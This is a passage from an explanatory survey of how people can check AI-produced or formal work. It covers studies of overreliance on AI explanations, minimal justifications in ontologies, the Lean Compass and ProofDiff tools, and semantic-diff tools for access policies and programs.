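The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one remedy, bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on accuracy, raised the share of rare targets that people found. It also raised false alarms, so people may partly have become more willing to report a target whether or not one was there. A comparable exercise for reviewers would mix statements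 known to be faulty into their work and tell them which ones they had missed.

Rare faults in a formal statement could be harder or easier to catch than rare targets in a visual search. A person who looks straight at a weapon in an X-ray image will often recognise it, but a person can read every symbol of a faulty definition without noticing the fault. Rarity would make that already difficult task harder. On the other hand, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. A specialist who spends an afternoon on one famous theorem is unlikely to drift as someone does after hundreds of similar images. A reader working through the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October would be more likely to.

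### Explanations that persuade

If people check poorly, an AI system could perhaps help them by explaining its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online participants. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% of the time on the logic questions, about as often as people working alone. Always agreeing with the AI was therefore a poor strategy, and participants could earn more by catching its mistakes.

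A comparison group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or sentences supporting the answer for the reviews, and short written arguments for the logic questions. The researchers took the arguments for the correct options from a preparation book and wrote equally concise ones for the wrong options, so a participant could see a reasonable-sounding argument for a wrong answer.

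Seeing the AI's answer and confidence did help. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also more accurate than the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the answer, they were 88% accurate. No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy further on any of the three tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often in both cases. On the book reviews, people shown explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants soon learned to rely on it less.

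They also tried having the AI highlight the best evidence for the opposite answer, alongside the evidence for its own, when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still couldn't work out the right answer.

The confidence score alone was useful in these experiments, and Dratsch has also recommended showing radiologists the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). But a score does not help people catch the mistakes an AI system makes with high confidence. A mistranslated definition could easily be one of these, since it may look like ordinary Lean code and compile without errors.

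### Explanations that people can check

People use some explanations to catch mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

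The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to how much effort the route saves. Solving a small maze takes little more work than checking a route, so the route saves almost no effort. In a large maze, following the route is much easier than finding the way out.

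The same information did not help when it was harder to use. People who were given the route in words ("left, up, right, up") over-relied on the AI about as much as people who saw only its answer. For another group, the researchers made checking very easy by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, though it had only 15 people. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, which suggests that specialists with a reputation at stake might check more carefully than paid volunteers.

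Fok and Weld, who both worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiments, offer an account of both sets of results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. An accurate description of how the AI system reached its answer may not do this. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise is not enough to verify that a film review is positive, because the rest of the review may be scathing.

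They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science. Finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. A highlighted route through a maze is also easier to check than to find.

To support the account, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. Some of those decisions look close, and multiple-choice questions with written rationales appear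 in both groups. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and saw behaviour change. Fok and Weld also limit their claim to decisions about single cases, and think that explanations which don't help with those may still help people audit or debug an AI system as a whole.

They also object to calling every acceptance of a wrong answer a failure. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI system 99.999% of the time, a person who is unsure should accept the system's answer, even on the rare occasions when it is wrong. This is reasonable advice for making decisions, but it doesn't make the person's approval a meaningful audit, because someone who always defers approves faulty artefacts along with sound ones. An organisation could leave the person out if it wants only the most accurate decision, but an independent check requires giving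 them something they can verify.

### Explaining a formal statement

An AI system can paraphrase a formal statement in English in seconds, but to check the paraphrase, the reader has to compare it with the Lean code, which is the work it was meant to save. On Fok and Weld's account, the paraphrase should therefore do little to help her judge whether the statement matches the intended theorem. It could also mislead her, as arguments for wrong answers did in Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, because it can describe the intended theorem well even when the code contains a faulty definition.

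A theorem about the definition is easier to check. The two results that identify Mathlib's zeta function work much like a highlighted route, since the reader has to understand their statements but not their proofs. An AI system can't fake this kind of explanation as it can a paragraph of English.

Few definitions come with results that determine them so completely. More often, an explanation can prove one answer but not the other. Fok and Weld point out that a legal route proves that a maze has a way out, while an illegal one doesn't prove that it has none. With fidelity, one example can usually prove only that a definition is wrong. If a definition of "even" counts 3 as even, it is wrong, but a reader who sees that it correctly classifies 2, 3 and 4 still doesn't know how it classifies other numbers.

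The person also has to know enough to recognise a failure, as Fok and Weld acknowledge. Everyone in the maze experiments could see when a line crossed a wall. But the students who misread "until" in Greenman and colleagues' study would have found an explanation in the form of another formula containing "until" no easier to check than the original.

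## Minimal justifications: showing only the part of a proof that matters

An author can also make an explanation easier to check by leaving out everything the conclusion does not need. Researchers have tested this idea on people mainly with ontologies, which are large sets of statements, called axioms, about a domain such as medicine. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from the axioms. Peñaloza notes in *Axiom Pinpointing* (2020) that ontologies with tens of thousands of axioms are now common. When a reasoner derives something absurd, such as that cell cultures do not exist, an engineer has to find the handful of axioms responsible and can't do so by reading the whole ontology.

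### Four axioms about surgeons

Suppose a hospital's ontology contains these axioms:

1. Every surgeon is a doctor.
2. Every doctor is a member of staff.
3. Every surgeon works in an operating theatre.
4. Everyone who works in an operating theatre is a member of staff.

It follows that every surgeon is a member of staff. A minimal justification for this conclusion, or simply a justification, is a set J of axioms from the ontology that meets two conditions:

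- The conclusion follows from J.
- The conclusion stops following if anyone removes one or more axioms from J.

Axioms 1 and 2 form one justification, and axioms 3 and 4 form another. The whole list is not a justification, because the conclusion still follows if you remove any one axiom.

A computer can find a justification by trying to delete each axiom in turn:

```
M := all the axioms
for each axiom a:
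    if the conclusion still follows from M without a:
        delete a from M
return M
```

For the hospital, the program runs as follows:

| Axiom tried | Axioms left without it | Does the conclusion still follow? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | Yes | Delete |
| 2 | 3, 4 | Yes | Delete |
| 3 | 4 | No | Keep |
| 4 | 3 | No | Keep |

The program returns axioms 3 and 4. If it had tried the axioms in the opposite order, it would have returned 1 and 2. One pass is enough in either order, because the program keeps an axiom only when the conclusion doesn't follow from the other remaining axioms, and deleting more of those can't make it follow. This reasoning requires a logic in which adding axioms never invalidates a conclusion, as is true of standard ontology languages.

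### When one justification misleads

Suppose the hospital starts bringing in visiting surgeons who are not on its staff. The conclusion is now false, and an engineer has to remove it. If her software shows her only axioms 3 and 4, she will probably delete axiom 4, since visitors work in theatres too. But axioms 1 and 2 will still imply that every surgeon is a member of staff.

To repair the ontology reliably, she needs all the justifications. The usual method is a hitting-set search, which Reiter devised for diagnosing faults. *Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies (Extended Version)* (2024) gives a version for ontologies. The program finds one justification, deletes one of its axioms and looks for another justification in what is left. It does this for every axiom in every justification it finds, until the conclusion no longer follows:

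```
{3, 4}
 ├─ delete 3 ──> {1, 2}
 │                ├─ delete 1 ──> conclusion gone
 │                └─ delete 2 ──> conclusion gone
 └─ delete 4 ──> {1, 2}
                  ├─ delete 1 ──> conclusion gone
                  └─ delete 2 ──> conclusion gone
```

This search cannot overlook a justification. Suppose it missed one, K. Every justification the program did find contains at least one axiom that isn't in K, since otherwise K would not be minimal. Some path down the tree therefore deletes nothing from K. The conclusion would still follow at the end of that path, which is impossible because the program ends a path only when the conclusion no longer follows. The paths also show the engineer which deletions would remove the conclusion. She has to delete at least one axiom from each justification, for example 2 and 4.

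Software can go wrong in the same way if it has only one justification. In *Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies (Extended Version)*, a robot's hands are full once it holds any two of three blocks, A, B and C. "Its hands are full" therefore has three possible justifications: it holds A and B, A and C, or B and C. A planner given only the first would try to make a robot holding B and C pick up A.

A reviewer who only wants to know whether a conclusion is true can stop once she finds one justification whose axioms are all true. If the only justification she has seen contains a false axiom, the conclusion may still be true, because another justification may support it.

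If a chain of reasoning has 20 steps, and either of two axioms could supply each step, the conclusion has 2²⁰ justifications, or about a million. Real ontologies seem to be much simpler. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 100,000 conclusions from 95 ontologies and found that over 85% had only one justification. Only 2.35% had justifications with no axiom in common, as with the surgeons. But the study tested all conclusions of the form "every A is a B", most of which had probably never puzzled anyone, so the conclusions that people ask about may be more complicated.

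They also give a fast way to warn the reader that other justifications exist. An axiom belongs to every justification if deleting it alone removes the conclusion. Software can test each axiom this way and compare those that pass with the justification on the screen. If the two sets match, that justification is the only one. The test took less than half a second on average, about as long as finding one justification.

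### Minimal does not mean easy

Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, showed people an example with five axioms:

- Every cell culture contains a cell and contains only cells.
- Every cell culture is a material object.
- Every material object contains an atom.
- Every cell is a compound.
- Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

It follows that there are no cell cultures. All five axioms are needed to reach this conclusion, and each looks reasonable on its own. The problem appears only when the reader combines the first three, which imply that every cell culture contains something that is both an atom and a cell. She may then notice that "contains" has two meanings. The first axiom is about what a culture directly consists of, while the third also counts the parts of those parts. A bare justification omits this intermediate step, and Borgwardt and colleagues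 argue that such steps can help people find a mistake even when every axiom seemed fine.

Some axioms are also easy to misread. "Every A has only Bs" does not imply that any A has a B, and "no cookie until the homework is done" means something different in temporal logic than in everyday speech. A reader who misreads an axiom will misunderstand the justification, however short it is.

Deleting whole axioms can leave unnecessary parts in those that remain. For example, the conclusion needs only the second half of the first axiom about cell cultures, which says that the cultures contain only cells. Researchers call a justification laconic if it has no such unnecessary parts. Peñaloza describes laconic justifications as one remedy for hard cases. Another is to combine several axioms into a lemma, which hides detail and gives the reader a place to stop and think.

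A minimal justification can also be long. Peñaloza illustrates this with a network of one-way links, where each link is an axiom and the conclusion is that a traveller can get from u to w. The three justifications have one, two and three links, and all are minimal because removing any link breaks the route. Volunteers met this limit with the Riemann proof, where deleting the unused parts saved far less than Sernau's rewrite did.

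### What people understood

Horridge, Bail, Parsia and Sattler ran experiments on what makes a justification hard to understand. Borgwardt and colleagues, who cite those experiments, left bare justifications out of their own study because they had chosen examples that earlier researchers found difficult. They compared fuller proofs, written as English text or as a tree of formulas, with either every step shown or the easy steps merged.

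Sixteen students with some training in logic each worked through four proofs while thinking aloud on video. They rated the short proofs as easier than the long ones in both formats. Their experience with logic did not change which format they found easier. These ratings measure perceived difficulty, though, and people can find an explanation easy without understanding it.

The team then tested understanding directly in *In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021), which gave 173 people recruited online four proofs, each in a different format: a fixed tree, a tree they could expand and collapse, a fixed text, and a text they could reveal one sentence at a time. For some questions, participants had to identify which statement could replace a step in the proof. For others, they had to find the errors in a summary of the proof, which is close to what an auditor does.

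The participants averaged 2.36 points out of 12. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, covers this experiment and three others, and reports no significant difference in scores between the formats. People with high scores on a general reasoning test averaged 2.87 points and the rest averaged 1.9, but no format helped either group. When participants ranked the formats, they preferred trees to text. Siu and colleagues had similarly found that people liked the English version of robot rules best but read it no more accurately.

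The questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference, because a format's benefit is hard to detect when nearly everyone scores close to zero. Alrabbaa and colleagues simplified the proofs for a last experiment, in which 108 people each saw only one format. The average rose to 2.30 out of 6, but they again found no advantage for either trees or text. Most participants had never worked with formal logic. They also received the same payment however well they did, and several rushed.

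None of the four experiments compared a proof with a bare justification. Alrabbaa and colleagues list this comparison as future work and expect it to show a larger difference than the one between trees and text. There is still little direct evidence on the main question, whether people understand a conclusion better from a minimal set of premises or from a longer argument.

The first experiment, which used proofs about real subjects, produced a more encouraging result for auditors by accident. Some participants spotted a dubious axiom immediately, without looking at the proof. For example, one training example included the axiom that every artist is a professional, although amateur artists exist. The researchers treated this as a design flaw because they wanted to measure how well people follow an argument, so in later experiments they replaced the real subjects with letters or with nonsense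 such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes". But an auditor's job is to spot dubious premises, and participants couldn't judge whether these premises were true. The low scores therefore show that people struggle to follow unfamiliar logic, but not that a doctor would struggle to pick out a false medical claim from a list of five.

### Lean Compass: what a theorem means

In an ontology, the axioms are claims about the world, so a justification contains exactly the claims that a person needs to check. But the premises of a Lean proof are mostly lemmas that the kernel has already checked, so a reviewer learns little from a minimal set of them about whether the theorem expresses the intended claim. To judge that, she needs to see the definitions that determine what the theorem means.

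Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, present a tool that finds these definitions. Lean Atlas draws the proof graph of a Lean project in a web browser. Its central algorithm, Lean Compass, takes a theorem that the reviewer has chosen and lists the items in the project that could affect its meaning. It works in five steps:

1. Collect every definition, theorem and axiom in the project. Leave out Lean's standard library and Mathlib, which the reviewer agrees to trust.
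2. Draw a link from each item to every other item it mentions. Record whether the mention is in the item's type or in its value. For a theorem, the type is the statement and the value is the proof. For a definition, the type describes what kind of object it is, and the value is its content.
3. Delete every link that comes from a theorem's proof.
4. Start at the chosen theorem and follow the remaining links as far as they go.
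5. List everything reached, and add every axiom in the project.

The theorem that n + n is even shows why the third step treats theorems and definitions differently:

```
double_even ── statement ──> IsEven ── content ──> multiplication (trusted)
     │
     └── proof (deleted) ──> Nat.two_mul
```

Lean Compass would list `double_even` and `IsEven`. `Nat.two_mul` is a library lemma, but the algorithm would drop it even if it belonged to the project, because only the proof mentions it. The algorithm does have to keep the body of a definition. `IsEven` takes a number and returns a claim about it, and that type is the same whether the author writes `n = 2 * k` or `k = 2 * n`. If the algorithm looked only at types, it would also never reach a faulty function used inside the definition.

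This list differs from a minimal justification. If library lemmas count as premises, a justification for `double_even` includes `Nat.two_mul`, because the proof needs it. Lean Compass leaves the lemma out, because a different proof wouldn't change what the theorem means. The list is also not strictly minimal, because it includes every axiom in the project, even those the chosen theorem never uses, and may include a definition that makes no difference to the theorem.

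Including too much is safer than leaving something out, because reviewers easily miss what an aid fails to flag, as the students in the flight simulator did. Yanahama and Sannai can argue that nothing left off their list affects the meaning of the theorem. If every item on the list and the trusted libraries are right, the theorem means what its author intended.

That guarantee requires the reader to understand the libraries as well as trust them. Yanahama and Sannai give the example of an AI system that formalises 3/2 = 1.5 without specifying the type of number. Lean may treat the numbers as natural numbers, for which division discards the remainder, so that 3/2 is 1. Lean's definition of natural-number division is correct, but it is the wrong one to use here, and a reviewer has to know how it works to see the mistake.

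### From 227 items to 14

Yanahama and Sannai tried the algorithm on 38 theorems from six projects. Their main example is the theorem `IsBrownian_brownian`, from a formalisation of Brownian motion, a mathematical model of continuous random movement. The theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on 227 items in the project. Lean Compass leaves 14 of them, a reduction of 93.8%.

The results varied widely:

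| Project | Theorem | Items before | Items left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | `MediumPNT` | 309 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | `classical_carleson` | 1,963 | 5 | 99.7% |
| Brownian motion | `IsBrownian_brownian` | 227 | 14 | 93.8% |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | `forest_complement` | 885 | 105 | 88.1% |
| Physics library | `wicks_theorem` | 196 | 94 | 52.0% |
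| Fermat's Last Theorem | `Mazur_Frey` | 23 | 16 | 30.4% |
| Digital signatures | `random_oracle_composition` | 9 | 8 | 11.1% |

The count includes the theorem itself, so the reviewer of `MediumPNT` has to read only its statement. Every definition the statement uses is in the trusted libraries. The Riemann proof was similar, since its statement came straight from Mathlib.

The percentages are a poor guide to how much reading remains. The reduction for `forest_complement` is 88.1%, but a reviewer still has 105 items to read. `random_oracle_composition` has the smallest reduction and leaves only eight items. The percentage mostly reflects how much of the original network was proofs. A reader with an independent 1% chance of error on each item would get all 14 Brownian motion items right about 87% of the time, but all 105 `forest_complement` items right only about 35% of the time.

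The starting figures also overstate the tool's benefit. An experienced Lean user already knows that she can skip the proofs, so she would not have planned to read all 227 items. For her, the tool is useful mainly because it traces the definitions automatically, without missing any that are several layers down. OpenAI had already done part of this work in August with separate statement files, which were 379 times smaller than the proofs. Readers still had to judge the definitions in those files, and they would have to do the same with Lean Compass.

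The list doesn't show whether a proof is complete, so a reviewer also has to check for `sorry`. The Fermat project, for example, is still under way.

Yanahama and Sannai only counted items. They say they haven't measured how much time the tool saves, and they plan experiments with mathematicians. They report no test of whether reviewers who use the list catch more faulty definitions. Reviewers may read 14 definitions more carefully than they would search a graph of 227 items, but the short list may also lead them to assume that someone has already done the difficult part.

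### ProofDiff: comparing two arguments

Lean Compass ignores proofs, but sometimes the argument itself matters. Bastounis and colleagues had to work out by hand that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations differed from the manuscript's argument in places. *ProofDiff* (Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that helps people compare the arguments in two written proofs.

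ProofDiff first turns each document into an argument map, a network of claims and proof steps. A program divides the text at its headings, theorems and proofs. A language model then describes each part and identifies which other parts it relies on. Every item in the map links back to the passage it came from, so the reader can check the model's description against the original. The system then proposes matches between the two maps. It can also match several steps in one proof to a single step in the other. Reviewers can correct the maps and the matches, and the system records their changes.

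Tsafrir and colleagues tried ProofDiff on four pairs of short proofs written by AI systems. In one pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro had rewritten a Claude proof that there are infinitely many primes, following the same outline. ProofDiff matched everything except the definition of a prime, which the original stated and the rewrite left out. A reviewer would want to know about that omission. Another pair proved the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality by two different methods. ProofDiff matched the shared definition and the theorem with high confidence, but not the two proofs.

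These examples are easy. Each map had 4 to 11 items, and the two Cauchy–Schwarz proofs came from prompts that asked for different methods. ProofDiff proposed 21 matches, 12 of them above the confidence level that Tsafrir and colleagues chose for display. They inspected all 21 themselves, with no independent reviewer. They say that the examples show feasibility rather than typical performance, and that the confidence scores are not probabilities. A missing match doesn't prove that a step is new, because the system may have failed to find its counterpart.

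ProofDiff would be of limited use for the Navier–Stokes comparison. It accepts PDF and TeX, the format mathematicians write papers in, but not Lean code, so someone would first have to turn the Lean proof into prose and check that the prose was faithful. Even then, the important difference could be between two passages that ProofDiff matches. For example, the two versions of the lemma about undoing a derivative differ by one derivative of F but serve the same purpose, so a sensible system would pair them. ProofDiff does not yet label matched passages as unchanged or altered, so the reviewer would have to spot the extra derivative herself. Tsafrir and colleagues report no test of how often reviewers notice such differences, with or without ProofDiff.

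## Semantic diffs: showing what a change does

ProofDiff compares the arguments in two documents. A reviewer can also ignore how a new version is written and look only at the cases where it gives a different answer. If P is the old version, P′ is the new one and X is the set of possible inputs, their semantic diff is:

```
{ x in X : P(x) ≠ P′(x) }
```

For the two definitions of "even" that differed by two swapped letters, this set is the odd numbers. The set is infinite, but "the odd numbers" describes it completely.

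### One word in a hospital's rules

Suppose a hospital lets people open a patient's record if they are doctors and work in the patient's department. The hospital now wants doctors to be able to cover for colleagues in other departments. An AI system changes the rule from "doctor and same department" to "doctor or same department".

| Who asks to open the record | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
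| Doctor, same department | Allowed | Allowed |
| Doctor, another department | Refused | Allowed |
| Nurse, same department | Refused | Allowed |
| Nurse, another department | Refused | Refused |

A text diff shows one changed word, while the semantic diff consists of the two middle rows. The hospital wanted to give access to doctors from other departments, but it did not ask to give access to nurses. To catch the mistake, the reviewer only has to decide whether a nurse should be able to open the record, without working out what "or" does to the rule. If the AI system had shortened the rule to "doctor", the diff would have contained only the row the hospital wanted.

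### Margrave

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes an administrator who learns that her company is publishing confidential data on a public web page. She hurriedly edits the access rules and the data disappear, but she doesn't know what else she has changed. Fisler and colleagues built a tool called Margrave to find such changes by comparing two versions of a policy written in XACML, a standard language for access rules.

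Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable" (no rule covers the request). It then follows both diagrams at once and records the pair of answers at the end of each path. For the hospital, the result is:

```
doctor?
 ├─ yes ─> same department?
 │          ├─ yes ─> allowed before, allowed now
 │          └─ no ──> refused before, ALLOWED NOW
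 └─ no ──> same department?
            ├─ yes ─> refused before, ALLOWED NOW
            └─ no ──> refused before, refused now
```

This diagram covers every combination of answers, whereas testing would cover only some requests. It usually stays small because Margrave merges identical branches and drops questions that make no difference.

Fisler and colleagues tried Margrave on a university's grading policy. Faculty could assign and view both internal and external grades, and students could receive external ones. Someone then added teaching assistants and carelessly gave them the same rights as faculty. Margrave listed eight kinds of request that the new version permits and the old one did not. One of the eight lines reads:

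```
00101001  N->P
```

Each digit is the answer to one question. The three 1s stand for external grades, assigning and teaching assistant, and `N->P` means the request changed from "not applicable" to "permit". The eight lines describe only four new powers, to view or assign either internal or external grades. Each power appears twice because a teaching assistant may or may not also be registered as a student.

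Fisler and colleagues argue that a vigilant user would notice at once that external grades should not be on the list. That is plausible for eight lines that someone has already decoded. But they did not test the claim on users, and they say the raw output is not ready for end-users.

A later mistake in the same example is harder to see. The university lets relatives of faculty take courses and so receive grades. The new permissions are all for receiving grades, as intended, but some apply to people who are also faculty. The reviewer has to infer from this that a professor married to another professor could now both assign and receive grades.

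Reviewers can also query the diff instead of reading it. For example, a reviewer can use Margrave to check that adding teaching assistants left access to external grades unchanged. She only has to state what the change should leave alone, which is much easier than specifying the whole policy, but she still has to think of checking external grades.

### Amazon's check for new access

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has offered a comparison of this kind since November 2023 for the policies that determine what people and programs may do in a customer's account. One example in AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* is a policy that lets people start and stop a virtual machine if a tag on the machine names them as its owner. The new version leaves out the tag condition, and the check returns FAIL.

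AWS's CheckNoNewAccess looks only for requests that the new version of a policy allows and the old one refused. According to its reference page, PASS means there are none, and FAIL means the new policy "might" allow some. The check ignores requests that only the old version allowed, so a policy that locked everyone out would pass.

AWS's *check-no-new-access* doesn't give the reviewer much detail. In one example, a policy for stored files gains one permission, and the tool returns FAIL with a note that the new access is in statement 0. The policy has only one statement, so a reviewer would learn more from the text diff, which shows the added line.

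The check is more useful for deciding which changes people need to read. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams approve conforming policies automatically and inspect the rest more closely.

### Cedar Analysis

In June 2025 AWS released tools for comparing rules in Cedar, its open-source language for access policies in applications. As AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains, the comparison works in both directions and gives one of four verdicts:

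| Verdict | Newly allowed requests | Newly refused requests |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | None | None |
| More permissive | Some | None |
| Less permissive | None | Some |
| Incomparable | Some | Some |

AWS's example is a photo-sharing application whose developer wants to split one long rule into three shorter ones without changing what it does. In condensed form, the two versions are:

```
old:  owner or (image and not private)
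new:  (owner or image) and not private
```

Cedar Analysis translates both versions into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for a request satisfying a formula or proves that none exists. To find newly refused requests, the solver looks for one that satisfies "old and not new". Here that formula simplifies to "owner and private", which means the new version denies people access to their own private photos.

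In AWS's example, the developer sees a table with one row for viewing and one for commenting, both marked "Less Permissive". The table doesn't mention private photos, so she has to find the cause herself. But she didn't mean to change anything, so those two verdicts are enough to stop her from releasing the new version. AWS describes the command-line tool as a reference implementation, and another tool built on the same translation could print an example request.

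AWS wrote the translator in Lean and proved it correct, so if the verdict is "Equivalent", no request gets a different answer, and if the tool reports a difference, at least one does. AWS also says the results match exactly how policies will behave in production. The proof alone can't establish that, because applications run a separate version of Cedar written in Rust.

### Why ordinary programs are harder

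Evaluating an access policy takes a limited number of checks, but a program can loop indefinitely, so no tool can always find the semantic diff between two versions of a program.

Lahiri (2015), in *Differential and cross-version program verification*, explains the problem in a tutorial on SymDiff, a Microsoft tool for comparing two versions of a program. He calls two procedures partially equivalent if they give the same output on every input for which both finish. Suppose a tool could always decide this. Someone who wanted to know whether a program Q ever stops could give the tool these two versions:

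```
old:  return 0
new:  run Q, then return 1
```

If Q stops, the outputs differ. If Q never stops, the new version has no output, so the two are partially equivalent. The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

One way around this is to bound the search, for example by following each loop for at most ten passes. The tool can then check every path within the bound, but it will miss a difference that first appears on the eleventh pass.

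Another way is abstraction, which treats a procedure that both versions call as a sealed box that returns equal outputs for equal inputs. This often makes a proof possible, but it also causes false alarms. If the old version sorts a list and the new one reverses the list before sorting it, the results are the same, but a tool that treats the sort as a sealed box has to report a possible difference.

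Even a correct change may need a proof that the tool cannot find alone. Lahiri compares two ways of computing a factorial:

```
f1(n)    = 1 if n = 0, otherwise n × f1(n − 1)
f2(n, a) = a if n = 0, otherwise f2(n − 1, a × n)
```

The aim is to show that f1(n) always equals f2(n, 1). Induction on this claim fails because a is no longer 1 after one step of f2. The proof needs the more general fact that f2(n, a) = a × f1(n). SymDiff can generate simple candidate relations between the two versions, such as one variable never exceeding its counterpart, but this equation is more complicated than those.

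*SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that compares two versions of a program by translating both into a common intermediate language, so it can handle programs written in C, C# or machine code. Microsoft used it to compare the output of different versions of its .NET compiler, and it found several bugs. This was a favourable case because the outputs were supposed to behave identically, so any difference was suspicious. Most software changes fix a bug or add a feature, so the two versions should differ, and the reviewer has to separate the intended differences from the unintended ones.

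### A witness for a swapped condition

Lahiri therefore also describes a narrower comparison, which looks for inputs on which the new version fails and the old one did not. His example copies text from one place in memory (`src`) to another, stopping at the end of the text or when the space runs out:

```
old:  while (i < size − 1  and  *src is not the end)  copy one character
new:  while (*src is not the end  and  i < size − 1)  copy one character
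```

The new version only swaps the two conditions. The order of an "and" doesn't matter in ordinary logic, but C evaluates the left side first and skips the right side if the left is false. The tool reports a witness in which `size` is 0 and `src` is a null pointer, which doesn't point to any valid data. In the old version, the first condition is false because there is no space, so the program never reads from `src`. The new version reads from `src` first and crashes.

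A programmer can run this case and watch it fail, but witnesses are not always so clear. *Understanding Counterexamples for Relational Properties with DIbugger* notes that people often can't see why a reported input violates the property, and presents a debugger that helps them examine the runs involved. A witness is also only one member of the diff, so its value depends on which member the tool picks.

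### What "no difference found" means

A reviewer who sees an empty diff has to know how the tool produced it:

| Method | What a clean result means |
|---|---|
| Cedar Analysis, "Equivalent" | Every request gets the same answer |
| AWS's check for new access, PASS | The new version allows nothing that the old one refused, but it may refuse more |
| Proof of partial equivalence | The outputs agree on every input for which both versions finish |
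| Bounded search | The outputs agree on every run within the bound |
| Generated tests | The outputs agree on the inputs in the tests |

Partial equivalence can hold vacuously, like the CombiBench theorem. If a change makes a program hang forever on every input, there is no input for which both versions finish, so the two versions are partially equivalent and the change would pass.

A tool may also fail to reach a verdict. Glock, Pichler and Pinzger (2023) note in *PASDA* that existing tools then report only "unknown", which gives the user no information about whether the versions differ. Their own tool adds a best-effort guess. If a review page displayed "unknown" as an empty list, people would probably think nothing had changed. Students in Skitka's flight simulator similarly missed events that the aid did not announce.

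Generated tests give the weakest assurance, but they work on ordinary code. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to write tests for a change and runs them on the code before and after it. It counts a difference if the outputs don't match, only one version produces an error, or the two produce different types of error. It repeats every test and discards those whose results vary.

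The model often needs help writing tests that reach the changed code. In one example, the change is inside a private function, `_run_validator`, which users can't call directly. DiffTestGen traces calls backwards from that function, finds that the public function `validate` leads to it, and includes this in its instructions to the model. It then gives the model a list of the changed lines its tests have not yet reached.

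DiffTestGen found a difference in behavior for 78.2% of 463 proposed changes to popular Python projects. Some of the other 100 or so changes may have been harmless tidying, but the tests can't show which. A test can also run a changed line without revealing what the change does. For example, a test in which a doctor opens a record in her own department runs the hospital's new rule but gets the same answer as before.

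### Limits for the reader

A correct diff can be too large to read. Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of a working system for managing conference papers. The policy involved 50 yes-or-no facts, which can combine in about 10¹⁵ ways. Margrave compared two versions in two milliseconds, but the resulting diagram had 1,133 nodes. The diagram of the policy itself had 817, after they had excluded impossible combinations. The comparison diagram also records unchanged answers, so 1,133 is not the number of changes, but nobody could review a change by reading it.

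Grouping differences helps when many of them have the same cause. Lahiri, Sinha and Hawblitzel (2015) describe thousands of failed comparisons from compiler testing, where the same alarm appeared in hundreds of test programs. A reviewer would want to see that alarm once, with its cause.

A diff also omits anything missing from its model of the system. The hospital table covers only doctors and nurses, so it doesn't show that the new rule also lets a receptionist in the same department open the record. Margrave's results can have the same gap, because some of its operations rely on a complete list of the values an attribute can take. Users can also exclude combinations they consider impossible, such as someone who is both a student and a faculty member. Whether that combination is really impossible depends on how the university hires people, which Margrave can't check. AWS's check compares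 two policy documents, but a person's actual access may depend on other policies too.

Finally, comparing two versions of a program won't reveal a fault they share. In Lahiri's tutorial, the old version of the copying program, which he labels correct, writes an end marker after the loop even when `size` is 0, which is one byte more than a space of that size can hold. The new version does the same.

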